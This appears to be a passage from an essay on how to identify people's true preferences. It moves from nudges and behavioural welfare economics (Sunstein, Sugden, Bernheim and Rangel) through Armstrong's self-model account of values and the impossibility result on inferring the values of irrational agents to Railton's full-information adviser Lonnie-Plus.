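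Nothing comparable settles what a mug is worth to someone. In another experiment they describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said whether they would sell it back for those sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The valuations differ because people are more sensitive to losses than to gains, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

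Some economists would use a theory of rational choice to decide. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to earlier questions about risky treatments. They propose correcting the answers so that the patient always prefers the treatment with the higher expected utility.

Infante and colleagues test this proposal on the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Let *m* be the utility of $500,000, *n* the utility of $2,500,000, and 0 the utility of winning nothing. Choosing the certain $500,000 requires *m* > 0.1*n* + 0.89*m*, or 0.11*m* > 0.1*n*. Choosing the 10% chance of the larger prize requires 0.1*n* >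 0.11*m*, so no utilities satisfy both conditions.

The proposed correction assumes that people give probabilities distorted weights when they choose. For example, the difference between 99% and certainty may count for more than the difference between 10% and 11%. The economist replaces these weights with the true probabilities. Infante and colleagues ask where the mistake is supposed to be. The experimenter has just told people the probabilities, and they could repeat them correctly if asked. They choose as if they held false beliefs about the odds, but that doesn't mean that they hold any.

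### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Purification works only if, beneath their errors, people have stable preferences that don't change with the order of the trays. Infante and colleagues therefore object that it assumes a rational agent inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have studied many of the faults in the shell, but nobody has explained what mental process gives the inner agent complete and consistent preferences.

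A defender might identify the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking and the shell with quick, automatic reactions, a division many psychologists accept. Infante and colleagues reply that automatic thinking evolved first. Reflection developed on top of it and may mainly help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect reflection to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

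Their main argument is a thought experiment about SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, his choices show Joe's latent preferences. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this knowledge may not determine which is better overall. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever dessert is more prominent. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. If there is none, his choices can depend on the order of the trays even though he makes no errors.

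Hausman would say that the position of a tray is no reason to value the cake more. SuperReasoner can agree and still take the nearer dessert, because he can consider neither one better. If we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference, and it would be strange to say that Joe had that preference all along.

This argument is convincing when a person's reasons don't rank the options, but it doesn't show that latent preferences never exist. If Joe had a severe nut allergy and the cake contained almonds, SuperReasoner would choose the fruit wherever it was placed. If Joe chose the cake because he had missed the label, he would be making a mistake by his own standards.

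A defender could also give up the inner agent and say that purified preferences are Joe's preferences after the smallest changes that make them consistent. But there may be several ways to do this, as Nesov's opponent complained about utility functions. Infante and colleagues don't object to economists tidying up preferences to use a model, provided the economists don't claim to have discovered what people really wanted.

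### What Sunstein and Sugden disagree about

Sugden had made part of this case in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), and Sunstein's article was a response to it. Sunstein's best argument is that most nudges raise none of these puzzles. He imagines Luke, who has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication. Luke's doctor sends him text reminders, and he is glad to get them. He also imagines Edna, who has long meant to join her employer's pension plan but never has, so she welcomes automatic enrolment. Sunstein compares such nudges to a satnav, which is better than the driver at finding the way, though the driver still chooses the destination. He openly accepts this kind of paternalism, which is about means.

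He adds people who know they lack self-control, such as a student who drinks more than she would like. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some issue with self-control.

Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, accepts the standard in cases like Luke's and the student's, but doubts that the student's problem is as common as the survey suggests. The survey question covered every part of life and any issue "large or small". It also began with "Many people believe", which he calls a classic nudge. He would rather look at how many people use devices that restrain them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period, and gamblers used it about 3,000 times a week. That is about 0.1% of users a week, or at most 6% over a year, even if no one used the button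 twice.

The button probably gives too low a figure, while the survey gives one that is too high. A gambler can want help without wanting to lose access to his account. Someone who explains away his own behaviour, like the smoker who decided that he must enjoy cigarettes a great deal, will not think he needs a button.

The two men disagree more deeply about people with no settled preference. In Sunstein's example, Thomas has a serious illness and cannot decide whether to have an operation. He agrees if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, but refuses if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be content either way, so the standard allows both kinds of advice. It would still rule out moving a cafeteria's salads to the front if the people who took them disliked them. To choose among the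 nudges that pass, Sunstein would look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they choose actively.

Sugden thinks that Thomas's preference depends on the context, and that the doctor changed the context rather than the preference. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation, then visits a medical website that stresses the risks shortly before the surgery. He may now wish he had refused. His judgement varies with how people present the choice to him, so it cannot determine how they should present it. Sugden concludes that Thaler and Sunstein need latent preferences after all, and so face all the problems that come with them.

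Sugden is right that Thomas's own judgement doesn't settle the matter. This holds even if Thomas never has second thoughts, because lasting contentment would support whichever advice he received. Looking at informed, active choosers would not obviously help either. They too would find the cafeteria's food in some order, and SuperReasoner shows that information alone may not stop that order from influencing their choices.

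Sugden also notices that Sunstein describes the standard in two ways. Sunstein first says that his guide is people's own judgements, then that it is their welfare, and that their judgements are a good way to test for it. If a person's judgement is only evidence about her welfare, it can be wrong, and the circularity problem does not arise. But then we need an account of welfare that doesn't depend on her judgement, and the director may sometimes be the better judge. If her judgement is itself the standard, no one can overrule her, but we have to say which of her conflicting judgements we mean. Sugden would hold Thaler and Sunstein to this second reading, which fits their slogan better but leaves them without an answer in cases like Thomas's.

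### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid latent preferences by relying on choices alone. They separate the things a person chooses between from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the order of the trays or the time of the decision. These may affect her choice, but an outsider judging what is good for her should not treat them as relevant. Their rule is roughly:

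x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions

Suppose the hurried office worker never takes stewed prunes when she could have cake or fruit salad, wherever the prunes are placed. Cake and fruit salad then both rank above prunes. Neither ranks above the other, because she takes whichever comes first. Cake and fruit are also unranked for the regular customer, who takes cake at 80% or 40% of lunches.

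The rule can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it cannot produce loops. The woman from the first section preferred box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1. For P* to form the same loop, she would have to refuse every box when offered all three, because each would be offered alongside one that ranked above it. If she must take one, the loop breaks. For example, if she takes box 1, she has chosen it while box 3 was available, so box 3 does not rank above it.

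Bernheim and Rangel show that no rule that always respects choice can rank more pairs of options than this one. This rule also avoids the circularity problem, because it never uses the person's self-model. If the office worker sincerely believes she prefers prunes to cake, her choices give us grounds to say she is wrong.

But the rule doesn't rank cake against fruit salad in the cafeteria, where the director needed advice. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to rank more options by leaving out choices the analyst judges to be a poor guide to welfare. If we leave out the office worker's lunches with cake in front, on the grounds that the sight of cake overwhelmed her, she always takes fruit salad in the remaining lunches, so fruit salad ranks above cake. If we instead leave out the lunches with fruit salad in front, on the grounds that the director was manipulating her, cake ranks above fruit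 salad.

Bernheim and Rangel recognise the problem in their own example of someone who prefers x to y when she chooses at the last moment, but y to x when she chooses in advance. Present bias produces this pattern. One analyst might leave out the last-minute choice because temptation distorted it. Another might leave out the early one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel write, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." They would rather keep both choices and accept that there is no ranking of x and y.

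According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice as suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out the course of action she desired. We can often check the first two without knowing what she prefers, for example by asking the office worker whether she knew about the syrup. But to say that the sight of cake kept her from doing what she desired, we must already know that she desired something else.

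Before leaving out any choices, the analyst must make a similar decision about what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the condition would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for you, so its colour is part of what is chosen. If you choose at the last minute, that is no longer true when the planner chooses for you, so the timing is an ancillary condition. By this test, the hunger of Read and van Leeuwen's workers when they ate would be part of what they chose, while their hunger when they filled in the order would be an ancillary condition. The test is sensible, but Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may classify conditions differently and reach different conclusions about welfare.

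Sugden's more radical solution is to value people's opportunities to choose without asking which preferences lie behind their choices. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives Sugden's criticisms, so those criticisms give little reason to go this far. His proposal would also be of limited use to the cafeteria director, because every arrangement leaves customers free to take any dessert and she still has to decide where to put the cake.

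### Leaving the last slice

Even a perfect method for discovering latent preferences might not tell the director what would make people better off. Suppose the office worker sees one slice of cake left and knows that the colleague behind her has had a terrible week. She is calm, knows the facts about cake, and would love the slice, but she prefers that he have it, so she leaves it for him. Her preference is real and she is right about what it is, but acting on it means she goes without the cake.

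The philosopher James Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, makes this point with someone who prefers to suffer a harm in another person's place. Her preference need not be irrational, so she would probably still have it if she were perfectly rational. But satisfying it need not make her better off, so purification would give the wrong answer about her welfare even if it worked as intended. Thaler and Sunstein's slogan does better here, because it is about what people judge would make them better off. The office worker can truthfully say that she would have been better off with the cake and that she preferred to leave it.

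An obvious repair is to count only preferences about one's own life. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) calls this the standard answer to the objection that people also prefer to give money to charity, but grants that where to draw the line is a subtle matter. If the office worker also wants to be a generous person, leaving the slice satisfies a preference about her own life, and we would need to know whether being generous benefits her or is only admirable.

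Fanciullo instead distinguishes two senses of "prefer". A behavioural preference reflects everything that motivates a person and always matches what she chooses. A genuine preference reflects only what attracts or repels her in its own right. In an example he borrows from Hausman, Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. She has a behavioural preference for the water but a genuine preference for wine. Fanciullo argues that a person's welfare depends on whether her genuine preferences seem to her to be satisfied.

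The theory has to account for people who are attracted to sacrifice. Fanciullo accepts that someone who longs to take another person's place gains a little when she believes she has done so. The pain may still leave her worse off overall. This account of the gain seems plausible for a brief glow of satisfaction, but it implies that she would gain just as much if she wrongly believed she had helped.

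On this account, a person can be wrong about what is better for her because she can be wrong about what genuinely attracts her. Fanciullo thinks people often misjudge their own feelings, so we cannot rely on what they tell us. He thinks their choices are even less reliable, since people go to the dentist when they would genuinely prefer to stay at home. He tentatively suggests that economists focus on giving people access to things that usually satisfy genuine preferences, such as health, work, hobbies and the company of others.

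## The anchored agent: defining values by the self-model

The cafeteria director could not tell from her customers' choices alone which influences on those choices were errors, but she might do better if she knew which influences the customers themselves regarded as errors. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence: self-modelling* (2018), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposes defining an agent's values in roughly this way. He was working on machines that learn what people prefer by watching them. Such machines must be able to distinguish which parts of people's behaviour to disregard.

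His example is anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just seen to affect an unrelated judgement. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate.

### A price with a random number in it

Armstrong's agent, whom we can call the buyer, sees a random whole number *n* from 0 to 99 and then says how much she would pay for an object X. The preceding post, *Beyond algorithmic equivalence: algorithmic noise*, gives her rule:

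H(*n*, X) = ¾V(X) + ¼*n*

V(X) is her own valuation of the object, which does not depend on the number. The buyer also has a model of herself, which she uses to plan ahead, and this model leaves the number out. The simplest model of that kind is:

Ĥ(X) = V(X)

Suppose V is $40 for a bottle of wine.

| Number she sees | What she offers | What she expects to offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $32.50 | $40 |
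| 40 | $40 | $40 |
| 90 | $52.50 | $40 |

If the shop charges $45, she expects never to buy the wine, but she buys it whenever *n* is above 60, which happens 39% of the time. If the shop charges $35, she expects always to buy it, but she doesn't when *n* is 20 or less.

The buyer's self-model plainly fails to predict her behaviour, but Armstrong suggests that it may still be the correct model of her values. He defines an agent's reward, his term for what it values, as the reward the agent models itself as having. The buyer models herself as caring about V(X), so by this definition the wine is worth $40 to her and the effect of the number is a bias.

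Armstrong had first tried to reach this verdict without a self-model, by looking at how the number affects the buyer's valuation. In the earlier post, she averages how much she needs the object, how she feels when she sees it and how it compares with similar things. A random number has no bearing on how much she needs wine, so if it changes that part of the valuation, it looks like an error. The case is less clear if the number affects her feelings. A scream would affect them too, and someone might conceivably enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has just heard. Armstrong found this approach unsatisfactory because his only reason for discarding the number was that doing so gave the right answer in this one case. The self-model gives him a principled reason, because the buyer herself does not consider the number relevant.

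But her self-model can leave out the number and still differ from V(X). Suppose she keeps accounts and learns what she offers on average. The numbers average 49.5, so she comes to model her offers as ¾V(X) + $12.40, still unaware that any number affects her. She now believes she would pay $12.40 for a pen she has no use for. If her values are whatever she models herself as having, the pen is now worth $12.40 to her, and keeping accounts has made her values worse. To avoid this, Armstrong needs a self-model that separates what she values from what merely influences her. He assumes she has one, but a model that only predicts her behaviour would not make that distinction.

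### Hiding the number from oneself

People also leave things out of their self-models because they have never noticed them. A tenant who learns that the smell of a stairwell has been affecting her choices may say that she does mind the smell and gladly add it to the list of things she cares about. In that case, its earlier absence from her self-model was no reason to call its influence a bias.

Armstrong's second version of the example deals with this. The buyer sometimes knows about the number's effect and sometimes doesn't. Before the number appears, she can block her later self from seeing it or let things proceed as normal. She blocks it whenever she knows about the effect.

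Suppose the wine costs $45. If it is worth $40 to her whatever the number, she loses $5 on 39% of occasions by seeing the number. Blocking it, so that she offers $40, saves her $1.95 on average. But if a high number really makes the wine worth more to her, so that its value is ¾V(X) + ¼*n*, then seeing the number helps her pick the occasions on which the wine is worth buying, and blocking it costs her $1.95 on average. A buyer who understands the effect and still blocks the number is behaving as though the wine is worth $40 whatever the number.

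This is much better evidence than an omission, because she knows the relevant fact when she acts. Smokers who ask someone to hide the packet give the same kind of evidence. But what she blocks still depends on how she sees herself. The landlord who thought himself hard-headed but was soft on tenants could have an assistant take all their calls, knowing exactly what those calls do to him. His sympathy would then have the same status as the buyer's random number. He may be right to disown it, but his arrangements hardly prove him right.

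### Generous by definition

Suppose a man earns $3,000 a month, gives $30 of it to charity, and believes he cares about strangers enough to give $300. He has never added up his donations. By Armstrong's definition, he values what he models himself as valuing, so he is a generous man and some bias accounts for the missing $270. If he came to think of himself as stingy, the same $30 would express his values perfectly. The circularity problem is that no discovery could show he had been wrong about what he valued.

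Under this definition, he can still be wrong about how much he gives, just as the buyer was wrong about her offers. The definition also fits people who care about strangers but keep forgetting to send the money. But it removes the distinction between these people and a man who merely likes to think well of himself.

The buyer who blocks the number suggests a way to recover that difference. We could show the man his bank statements and offer him a form that sets up a monthly transfer of $300. Someone generous and forgetful would probably be grateful. If this man reads the form, puts it in a drawer and goes on giving $30, we would start to doubt that he is generous. But then we are using his behavior to overrule his belief, which the definition does not allow.

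Two weeks later, Armstrong repeated in *Using lying to detect human values* that we use our models of our own values to define those values. He thinks people also use their self-models to interpret one another. Because the models are broadly similar, people tend to agree about who wants what, and values feel like facts. He therefore suggests training an AI to recognise lies about ordinary facts and then applying it to what people say about their values.

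Such a detector would catch someone whose stated preferences differ from his believed preferences. The man with the $30 would pass, because he believes what he says. A commenter on the post raises this objection, saying that in most cases he had observed, people who claimed values they obviously lacked were not lying. They believed that they were kind or loved animals, and overlooked behaviour that was striking to everyone else.

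Errors of this kind may be systematic. *The Active Self*, part of a series on intuitive self-models, argues that people tend to regard motivations that fit their picture of themselves as their own "desires", and those that don't as "urges" that come from outside. It also argues that the self these desires supposedly belong to does not correspond to anything real. If this is right, the line between value and bias in someone's self-model partly reflects how he would like to see himself. Armstrong's definition would then count that person's more flattering mistakes about his values as true.

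### Changing one's mind about heroin and bacon

A commenter on Armstrong's original post agreed that an agent should be able to make a decent attempt at saying which of its drives are biases, but pointed out that people keep changing their minds about this. He imagined a philosopher who used heroin and could not decide whether it satisfied his preferences as a whole. Introspection, an argument or a brain scan might each change his mind, even though the experience of taking the drug stayed the same. Under the definition, heroin would switch between being one of his values and being a bias each time he changed his mind.

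The commenter adds that the philosopher may never know when he has finished revising his view. We could use the view he would settle on after long thought, but he might never settle, or there might be no fact about whether the drive is a value. Armstrong called these changes of opinion one of the major issues. He also thought it "fundamentally indeterminate in principle" whether some drives are values or biases, though we can make good judgements in practice. This concedes a lot, because if the self-model defined a person's values, the question would have a definite answer whenever the self-model contained one.

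Armstrong gave his fullest answer at the end of March 2018, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. In this version, an AI measures how strongly a person accepts each of many statements about values, on a scale from 0 to 100, and combines them, whereas he had earlier accepted the whole self-model as it stood. He wants a method that is adequate and covers all of a person's values, even if it involves some arbitrary choices.

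His example is someone who likes eating bacon and wants to stay slim. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the person accepts "I like eating bacon" with a weight of 40 and "I want to keep slim" with a weight of 60. The AI multiplies each weight by how well a way of living satisfies that value, then adds the results.

| | Bacon | Slimness | Total with slimness at 60 | Total with slimness at 14.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
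| Always indulges | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Sometimes indulges | 0.7 | 0.6 | 64 | 36.6 |
| Never indulges | 0 | 1 | 60 | 14.3 |

Given the weights he places on his values today, he should sometimes indulge. The AI does not have to call either value a bias, so it can treat the contradiction as a trade-off. If he also accepts "I'm not worried about my weight", the weight placed on slimness falls, but never below zero, because not caring about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

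The last column shows how Armstrong deals with error. People sometimes think they want something, get it, and find that they don't. He therefore replaces the weight *w* that a value has today with an average of the weights it would have on future days *t*:

W = Σ γ^t *w*(t) / Σ γ^t

With γ at 0.999, each day counts for slightly less than the one before. Suppose the dieter gives slimness a weight of 60 for 90 days and 10 after that. The discounted average of these weights is 14.3, so the AI should always let him indulge, even though he sincerely rejects that advice today. On this account, the man who thinks he is generous could also be wrong about himself, if his concern for strangers would fade once he saw what he had to give up.

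But the weight can fall from 60 to 10 for different reasons. The dieter might get slim and discover that he had only wanted to feel healthier. Or he might find the diet too unpleasant, give up and accept himself as he is. In the post, Armstrong describes someone who sees himself as disciplined but whom the AI expects to give up in this way, and calls this predictable moral change. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, even though the dieter has learned something in the first and may only have been defeated in the second. Averaging over future self-models avoids treating today's as infallible, but we still need to know which later changes are improvements.

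Armstrong tries to exclude some changes by counting only futures in which the person thinks about the matter without undue influence from the AI. He admits that he has not yet defined these futures and that the definition is vital. In his example, someone who has never considered liposuction would oppose it if they first read that "lazy people can cheat by" having it, and favour it if they first read that "efficient people can optimise by" having it. The person has no present opinion that we could use to judge which introduction was fairer.

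Correcting a factual mistake doesn't always settle what someone values either. Armstrong imagines someone who eats pork but opposes liposuction because she believes humans have souls and pigs do not. If she stops believing in souls, she might give up pork because pigs can suffer, or accept liposuction because there is no soul for it to defile. She might also keep both opinions and call them natural and traditional. All three revisions remove the false belief, but each leaves her with different values.

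Some people would also reject any account of their values just because a machine had computed it. Armstrong is not sure how to handle them, or how much it matters. He suggests that we might as well ignore the objection if someone would object equally to every answer.

### A man who always goes left

After all this, it is tempting to drop the self-model and learn what people value from what they do. Bernheim and Rangel tried something like this in the cafeteria, and found that the choices alone could not tell them which choices to leave out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person with three functions:

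- The reward function R gives a number for how much she values each action in each situation.
- The policy π gives the action she takes in each situation.
- The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her reasoning, including her biases.

A planner *p* and a reward function R together explain an agent's behaviour if *p*(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. An observer can see the policy, but has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

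To see the difficulty, take a man who comes to the same fork in the road every day and always goes left.

| How he values the roads | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Left 1, right 0 | Takes the road he values more | Goes left |
| Left −1, right 0 | Takes the road he values less | Goes left |
| Left 0, right 0 | Goes left whatever he values | Goes left |

A man who takes the left-hand road might be a rational man who likes it, a perverse one who dislikes it, or an indifferent one with a habit. The same three explanations fit any policy π, however complicated. Let R_π give 1 to whatever a person following π does in each situation and 0 to everything else. That person can then be a perfectly rational maximizer of R_π, a perfectly perverse minimizer of −R_π, or someone who values nothing and follows π regardless.

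If the man took $5 to go right, that would rule out a blind habit of going left, but not a habit of going left unless someone offers him $5. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the man's whole policy π, which includes what he would do for any sum on any day, and all three explanations still fit. Every reward function fits, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π.

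The same ambiguity arises between believable explanations, not only ones that seem far-fetched, like the perverse man and the indifferent man. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an agent presses one button until somebody outside presses a switch, and then the agent presses a different button. The switch might stand for brain surgery that forces the agent to act against its values. It might free the agent from social obligations, so that it can do what it wanted. Or it might change which button gives the agent pleasure. All three explanations fit the same button presses. There is a similar ambiguity about the singer who stopped caring about singing when she fell ill, and about the flat-hunter after her bad journeys.

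A helper that knows only the policy can also do a lot of harm. Suppose a machine must choose a road for the man at the fork, and each road can be worth anything from −1 to 1 to him. If it chooses left and he values left at −1 and right at 1, he loses 2 units. Tossing a coin limits his expected loss to 1 whichever road he prefers, and no other method can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general version of this result, by Everitt and colleagues, in which some reward function makes the loss at least half of the largest possible, whatever the helper does.

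### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not in general favour the man who likes the left-hand road over the one who hates it and always chooses badly, even though the first explanation seems simpler. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

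A short program can recover a person's policy from any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. A few lines of code can turn the policy into the rational, perverse and indifferent explanations, so these are about as short as an explanation can be.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has 1,000,000 bits. Applying a planner to a reward function takes 100 bits, and constructing any one of the three odd explanations from that program takes 200. Then every explanation needs at least 999,900 bits, and the odd ones need at most 1,000,200.

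A realistic explanation would say what she wants, which mistakes she makes in pursuing it, and which of those mistakes she makes more than others. It would include how far a random number changes her offer for wine, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate. The policy already contains everything she does, but a realistic explanation must also divide that behaviour into what she wants and what she gets wrong. If this takes another 50,000 bits, and we halve the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, we will be overwhelmingly confident that she is perfectly rational, perfectly perverse or indifferent to everything.

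Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer, but they do not prove it. Their main evidence is that people draw the line between wanting and error in different places. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Even the order of questions can affect how someone describes her own values. They conclude that we cannot simply use a person's own assessment of her rationality. This is also one of the best objections to defining her values by her self-model.

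They do prove that if a realistic explanation uses the planner *p* and the reward function R, then −*p* and −R fit equally well, where −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The second explanation is only two minus signs longer. So even if realistic explanations were short, simplicity would not distinguish a mother who loves her children and usually looks after them well from one who wishes them harm and usually fails to cause it.

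The result depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the code for the realistic explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which steps such as changing a sign take little code. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's argument, adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to the methods machine-learning researchers use to keep their models simple, though he thinks it suggests that these would fail too.

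A commenter on the repost thought a few obvious facts would be enough to solve the problem. That morning he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself in the gut. He took this to rule out the perverse explanation, but it does so only if we already assume that he would rather not be stabbed. Someone replied that each such assumption excludes some explanations, but so many remain that one would end up writing in all of a person's preferences by hand. They never agreed on how many assumptions would be needed.

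A deeper objection is that the competing explanations may not describe any real difference. A commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* imagines a chess program that looks for the move with the highest score. A second program reverses the scores and looks for the lowest, but its computer also reverses how it stores positive and negative numbers, so the same wires carry the same signals in both machines. If one program is rational and the other perverse, the difference exists only in our description. The commenter suspects that people are different because misery really does feel bad, which a formula with its signs reversed leaves out. A comment on *Is my result wrong?* similarly objects that the mathematics does not connect "values" with anything observable.

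Armstrong accepts that attributing a preference to someone means interpreting her. How much this matters depends on what "preference" means. If the man's preference is just his disposition to choose, he prefers the left-hand road, and an observer who knows his policy knows this. Similarly, the flat-hunter's weight of 0.7 is a fact about how she chooses, and the theorem doesn't change that. The theorem does affect preferences that a person's own choices can fail to serve, and we need preferences in this sense to call anchoring a mistake.

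### What an observer has to assume

People routinely attribute preferences to each other and mostly agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that cannot come from observation alone.

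Researchers who estimate people's preferences rely on such assumptions even when they don't mention them. In the formula that Morris and colleagues used for rental homes, *k* measures how closely a person's choices follow her weighted totals. If we reverse the sign of *k* and of every weight, all the probabilities stay the same. So if someone chooses spacious homes on quiet streets a hundred times, she may like space and quiet and usually pick the home she prefers, or she may like cramped flats on main roads and usually pick the home she likes less. Both explanations fit her choices equally well, and we accept the first because we assume that people tend to choose what they prefer.

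That assumption is almost certainly right about people looking for somewhere to live, but it isn't enough when their errors are systematic. Suppose an observer assumes that the anchored buyer offers what an object is worth to her, plus or minus random noise. After averaging her offers over many anchoring numbers, he would conclude that the $40 wine is worth $42.40 to her and the useless pen $12.40, and more offers would make him more certain of these wrong figures.

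Looking at how the person reaches her decision can help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings and has a full house, and of the 990 hands Bob could have, only a pair of tens would beat her. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These aims are exact opposites, but either could lead her to call.

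If we could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program, it would either estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance was above half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below half. Seeing which program she runs would tell us what she wants, provided that the parts labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" really represent those things. In a human brain, most of the work would be finding those parts and working out what they represent.

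Even then we need a normative assumption, and *Anchoring vs taste* gives an example. Someone watches a film and then offers £1 for a chocolate bar if the film showed a wheel landing on £0.01, and £3 if the wheel landed on £100. He also offers £1 if the film showed that the bar has no nuts, and £3 if it showed that the bar has nuts. His offers follow the same pattern in both cases, but we want to call only the effect of the wheel a bias.

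Suppose one part of his mind models the situation and sends a query to another part, which returns a price. The query includes the nuts when the film shows them, but when the film shows a wheel, the query covers only the bar, even though the wheel still affects the price. Armstrong assumes that anything the modelling part leaves out is irrelevant to what the agent values. On that assumption, the wheel's effect is a bias and the liking for nuts is probably a preference. He also describes an agent whose query includes the wheel and leaves out the nuts, though the nuts still affect the price. He accepts that caring about nuts is an irrational bias for that agent, though he would not call the agent human.

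This applies the self-model definition to the parts of a mind instead of to the agent's opinions about itself. It has the same weakness, since the modelling part could leave out something the agent cares about. Still, *Three anchorings* describes people's internal models of themselves and others as the most promising source of extra assumptions. Agreement between people gives this some support, since almost everyone thinks anchoring is an error and hardly anyone thinks liking nuts is one.

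The models are less helpful where people disagree. Armstrong gives the example of engineers who train a program to remove clickbait, which he roughly defines as something a person is likely to click on but would not ultimately want to see. The engineers rely on their own ideas about what users really want when they decide which examples to use, which mistakes to correct and when to stop. This works only if the users share those ideas, and the engineers get no warning when they don't.

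Recent experiments on language models come closer to examining the inside of a real chooser. Atkinson and colleagues (2026), for example, searched for the layers behind a model's choices and reports. But a weight that drives a choice may reflect a mistake as easily as a preference. Even if the anchored buyer reported with perfect accuracy that V(X) had a weight of three quarters and the random number a weight of one quarter, she would still have to decide whether the number was a bias.

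A normative assumption can also be reasonable but false. In the example from Heidhues and colleagues, the researcher trusted the smoker's accurate forecasts and so overestimated the weight the smoker gave to future harm. A machine that relied on the smoker's self-model would reach the same estimate. By Armstrong's definition, this would not be an error, because it is the weight the smoker models himself as having.

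## The adviser with full information

If a person's present picture of himself is a poor guide to what is better for him, he could ask someone who knows more, such as a version of himself with all the facts he now lacks. *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003) develops this idea with the story of Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluid would soon help, but he finds clear drinks distasteful.

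Lonnie knows he would take the milk if someone offered him both drinks, so he has not misjudged his preference. His mistake is to think that the milk would be better for him. The flat-hunter could have corrected her mistake by studying her past choices, but Lonnie's choices would only confirm that he wants milk.

### What Lonnie-Plus would advise

In Railton's test, we give Lonnie unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and full information about his body, mind, history and circumstances, including the laws of nature that govern them. Railton calls the improved Lonnie "Lonnie-Plus". We then ask what Lonnie-Plus would want the ordinary Lonnie to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in Lonnie's actual condition and circumstances.

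The question is roundabout because the two men need different things. Lonnie would benefit from seeing a pharmacist. Lonnie-Plus already knows what the pharmacist would say, so he doesn't want to see one himself, but he would want Lonnie to go.

Lonnie-Plus knows how much Lonnie dislikes clear drinks and how he would feel if he stayed dehydrated, so he would want to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. According to Railton, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts that would lead Lonnie-Plus to this wish, not because of the wish itself. These facts include the dehydration, Lonnie's tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. Railton calls them the "reduction basis" of the wish and says that they give Lonnie an objective interest in clear fluids. By his definition, something is non-morally good for a person if and only if it would satisfy one of that person's objective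 interests. "Non-morally good" means desirable for that person, whatever morality may require.

The verdict depends on what Lonnie is like. An equally dehydrated pilgrim might know all the facts and still want to finish her fast, in which case a drink before sunset would not be better for her on balance. But a change in Lonnie's opinion alone would not change the verdict. If he became convinced that milk was a cure, he would still be dehydrated and Lonnie-Plus would still recommend clear fluids. Railton therefore separates what is better for Lonnie from what Lonnie believes is better, without claiming that clear fluids have a value independent of him.

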